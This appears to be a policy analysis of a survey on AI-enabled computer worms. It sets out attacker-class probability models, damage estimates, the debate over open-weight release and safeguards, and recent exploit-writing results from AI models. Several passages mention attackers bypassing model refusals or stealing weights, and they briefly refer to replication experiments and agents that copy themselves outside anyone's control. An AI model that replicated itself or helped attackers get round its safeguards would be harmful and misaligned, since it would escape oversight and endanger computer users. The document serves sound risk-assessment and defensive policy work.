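The damage figures are much less convincing. Halstead and Righetti find the baselines implausible because the historical record suggests about $1 billion a year. Part of the excess probably comes from extreme cases. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of damage of $1–10 trillion, and a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in damage adds $5 billion to the expected total. Halstead and Righetti's rough ceiling for a single worm is much lower, at $150 billion. If the historical $1 billion rose in the same proportion as the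 respondents' estimates, the result would be $3–5 billion a year, not tens of billions.

Damage estimates are very uncertain even when they exclude the effect of AI. Halstead and Righetti infer from the experts' baseline probabilities annual damage of $2.4 billion from the first major worm, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. For the superforecasters, they infer $990 million, with an interval from $110 million to $7.8 billion.

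### From a capability to expected damage

Halstead and Righetti also built a model that breaks the risk into parts. It sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that the attackers can build a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to release it. If p is the result for each class, then

**chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)**

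**expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage per attack**

The model counts only the first major attack, because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators. The table shows Halstead and Righetti's own median inputs for a year without further AI progress, and the last column gives the resulting chance of an attack.

| Attacker | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack |
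|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | Under 0.01% |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal group | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State with about 100 specialists | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State with about 1,000 specialists | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a chance of about 4%. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is about $420 million a year.

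Lone professionals are willing to attack but lack the ability, so AI could change their row the most. If AI raised their chance of writing an elite exploit to 25% and changed nothing else, their chance of an attack would rise to 1.7% (25% × 8% × 85%), and the total would rise to about 6%. If the AI could also build the rest of the worm for them, the total would be about 25%.

Much therefore depends on whether an AI that writes exploits can also do the remaining work. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, since both tasks draw on general coding ability. The remaining work seems to be hard for people. After the US exploits leaked in 2017, anyone could use them, but it was North Korea and Russia that launched the two major worms that followed. Lone hackers might have managed it with more time, though, since most computers received the patch within a few months.

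The model probably understates the danger from lone hackers. It treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so an estimate of 25% becomes a one-in-four chance that all of them can write the exploit. The respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers. If a quarter of them could write the exploit, that would be thousands of people, and at least one would very likely be willing to use it. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

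When they simulated the uncertainty in all the inputs, the assumed capability added roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage.

### Which inputs matter most

Disagreement about attackers' motives greatly changes the estimated chance of an attack. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one ten-person team would be willing to attack at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. For the most capable states, the figures are 3%, 35% and 5% respectively. With the experts' medians, the formula gives a baseline chance of attack of about 38%. Replacing their 35% for the most capable states with Halstead and Righetti's 3% lowers it to about 11%.

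Good arguments support the lower figures. Worms are hard to control. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, also hit Russian companies. Criminals usually want money without too much attention, and the group behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because it had become too conspicuous. But motives can change in wartime, and some terrorist groups might not care about the consequences.

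How far a worm spreads affects the cost even more, because damage in the model can range from $1 billion to $150 billion. WannaCry had infected about 230,000 computers when a researcher activated its kill switch after seven hours. Infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours, so ten more hours at that rate would have brought the total to 78 million. Halstead and Righetti doubt that the damage would have grown in proportion, since owners would have disconnected their machines and a company that has already shut down loses less from further infections. The damage input changes the expected cost in dollars but not the threefold increase in risk, because it multiplies both the baseline and the conditional estimate.

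The calculation of added damage assumes that AI does not help defenders, although software companies could use the same models to find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise at first, for between two weeks and three months, because AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up users' installation of patches. They consider the longer-term effect unclear.

The damage estimates should not carry over directly to a worm that runs a model, because the Toronto worm spread far more slowly than WannaCry.

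### Why a conditional estimate is not a forecast

The experts' 41% is the chance of a very damaging worm if the assumed capability exists. A forecast also needs the chance that it exists:

**overall chance = chance of the capability × risk with it + chance of no capability × risk without it**

If the experts had thought there was a 10% chance of the capability being available in 2026, their overall estimate would have been 10% × 41% + 90% × 12%, or about 15%. The 10% is only an example, but the respondents did expect the capability to take years. According to the study's summary, the median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. The main text gives 2032 and 2030.

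Elite exploits may not account for all of the increase from 12% to 41%. Several respondents noted that AI this capable could also strengthen states and criminal groups, so they were partly imagining a world with better AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also uses AI progress scenarios and describes them as only "partially" identifying the additional risk.

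The model also starts every attack with a willing person, so it gives no estimate for the agents in METR's scenario, which nobody controls.

### The disagreement over releasing models

The survey compared unrestricted open-weight release with two alternatives. In one, companies keep the weights private, train the model to refuse requests for exploits and try to stop users from bypassing the refusals. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers get an unrestricted version four months before the company releases the weights to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either alternative would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

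Supporters of open release can argue that it lets many more defenders use the model. Security researchers have long shared tools that attackers can also use, and refusals can obstruct people trying to fix a flaw as well as those trying to exploit it. But anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

Respondents who favoured safeguards expected them to work best against hobbyists and lone professionals, the attackers who, in the model, gain most from AI. A company that hosts its own AI model can also look for suspicious patterns of use, although an attacker's requests may look much like a researcher's. Sceptics thought skilled groups would get past the safeguards, or steal the weights and sell exploits to others.

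Safeguards are likely to be less useful in practice than answers to the question about them suggest, because respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best available in August 2024. Open-weight models had already passed that level. Halstead and Righetti estimate that open models trail the frontier by about six months, after which attackers can switch to a model without safeguards.

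Early access for defenders has a similar time limit. Some respondents thought four months was too short to fix so many flaws, and others thought the later open release would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti's analysis partly supports these objections. They estimate that users install 90% of patches for widely used software within three months, but that the benefit of checking new software with AI before release would take 6 to 12 months to appear. So four months may be enough to patch flaws that defenders find quickly, but not to replace much of the vulnerable software.

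### How close AI had come to the assumed capability

When the survey ended in January 2026, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic's Mythos, previewed in April, produced 181 working exploits on the same task.

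Mythos also produced a remote exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that needed no action by the victim and gave full control of the machine. It fell short of the survey's definition of an elite exploit only because too few computers run FreeBSD. However, expert teams with very large computing budgets got these results, and the survey's scenario involves moderately skilled people working alone. The scenario also requires open weights, and Anthropic initially limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the threshold.

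The replication experiments tested whether agents could copy themselves to targets with weaknesses they could use without an elite exploit, and most attempts still failed. Anthropic's forecast for small models by the end of 2026 also concerns their ability to copy themselves, so it could come true without the survey's condition being met. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that worms might do serious damage by combining many weaker exploits or by adapting after release, and that these threats could arrive before AI can write elite exploits.

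### What a small sample can establish

The survey helps identify what people disagree about, such as the motives of states and criminal groups, but it cannot show what cybersecurity experts as a whole believe. Even with four randomly chosen experts, there is a one-in-eight chance that the profession's true median lies outside the range of their answers. These experts were not a random sample, because Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

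A larger survey would help with the first problem. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put similar conditional questions to 46 experts and 22 forecasters, and the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. But more respondents would not necessarily make the answers accurate, because nobody has much experience of such events.

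Better evidence and discussion can narrow disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw one another's estimates and the results of a real trial. Respondents to the worm survey could not discuss their answers or revise them after seeing other people's.

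Events in 2026 cannot show whether the estimates were right. No worm is publicly known to have caused anything near $10 billion in damage by early December, but this was the most likely outcome under every estimate. The estimated probability of no such worm was 88% on the experts' baseline, 95% on the superforecasters', and 59% on the experts' estimate with elite exploits widely available. The year also matched neither of the survey's scenarios, because AI kept improving but the assumed capability had not been shown to be widely available. Damage close to $10 billion would be hard to score, since Halstead and Righetti's calculations for NotPetya range from $2.6 billion to $17 billion.

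The forecasts of when the capability will arrive are easier to test, and Halstead and Righetti already think the predicted dates look too late after Mythos. Researchers could also run the study the survey imagined, by giving moderately skilled hackers three months with a frontier model in a controlled setting and counting how many produce an elite exploit.
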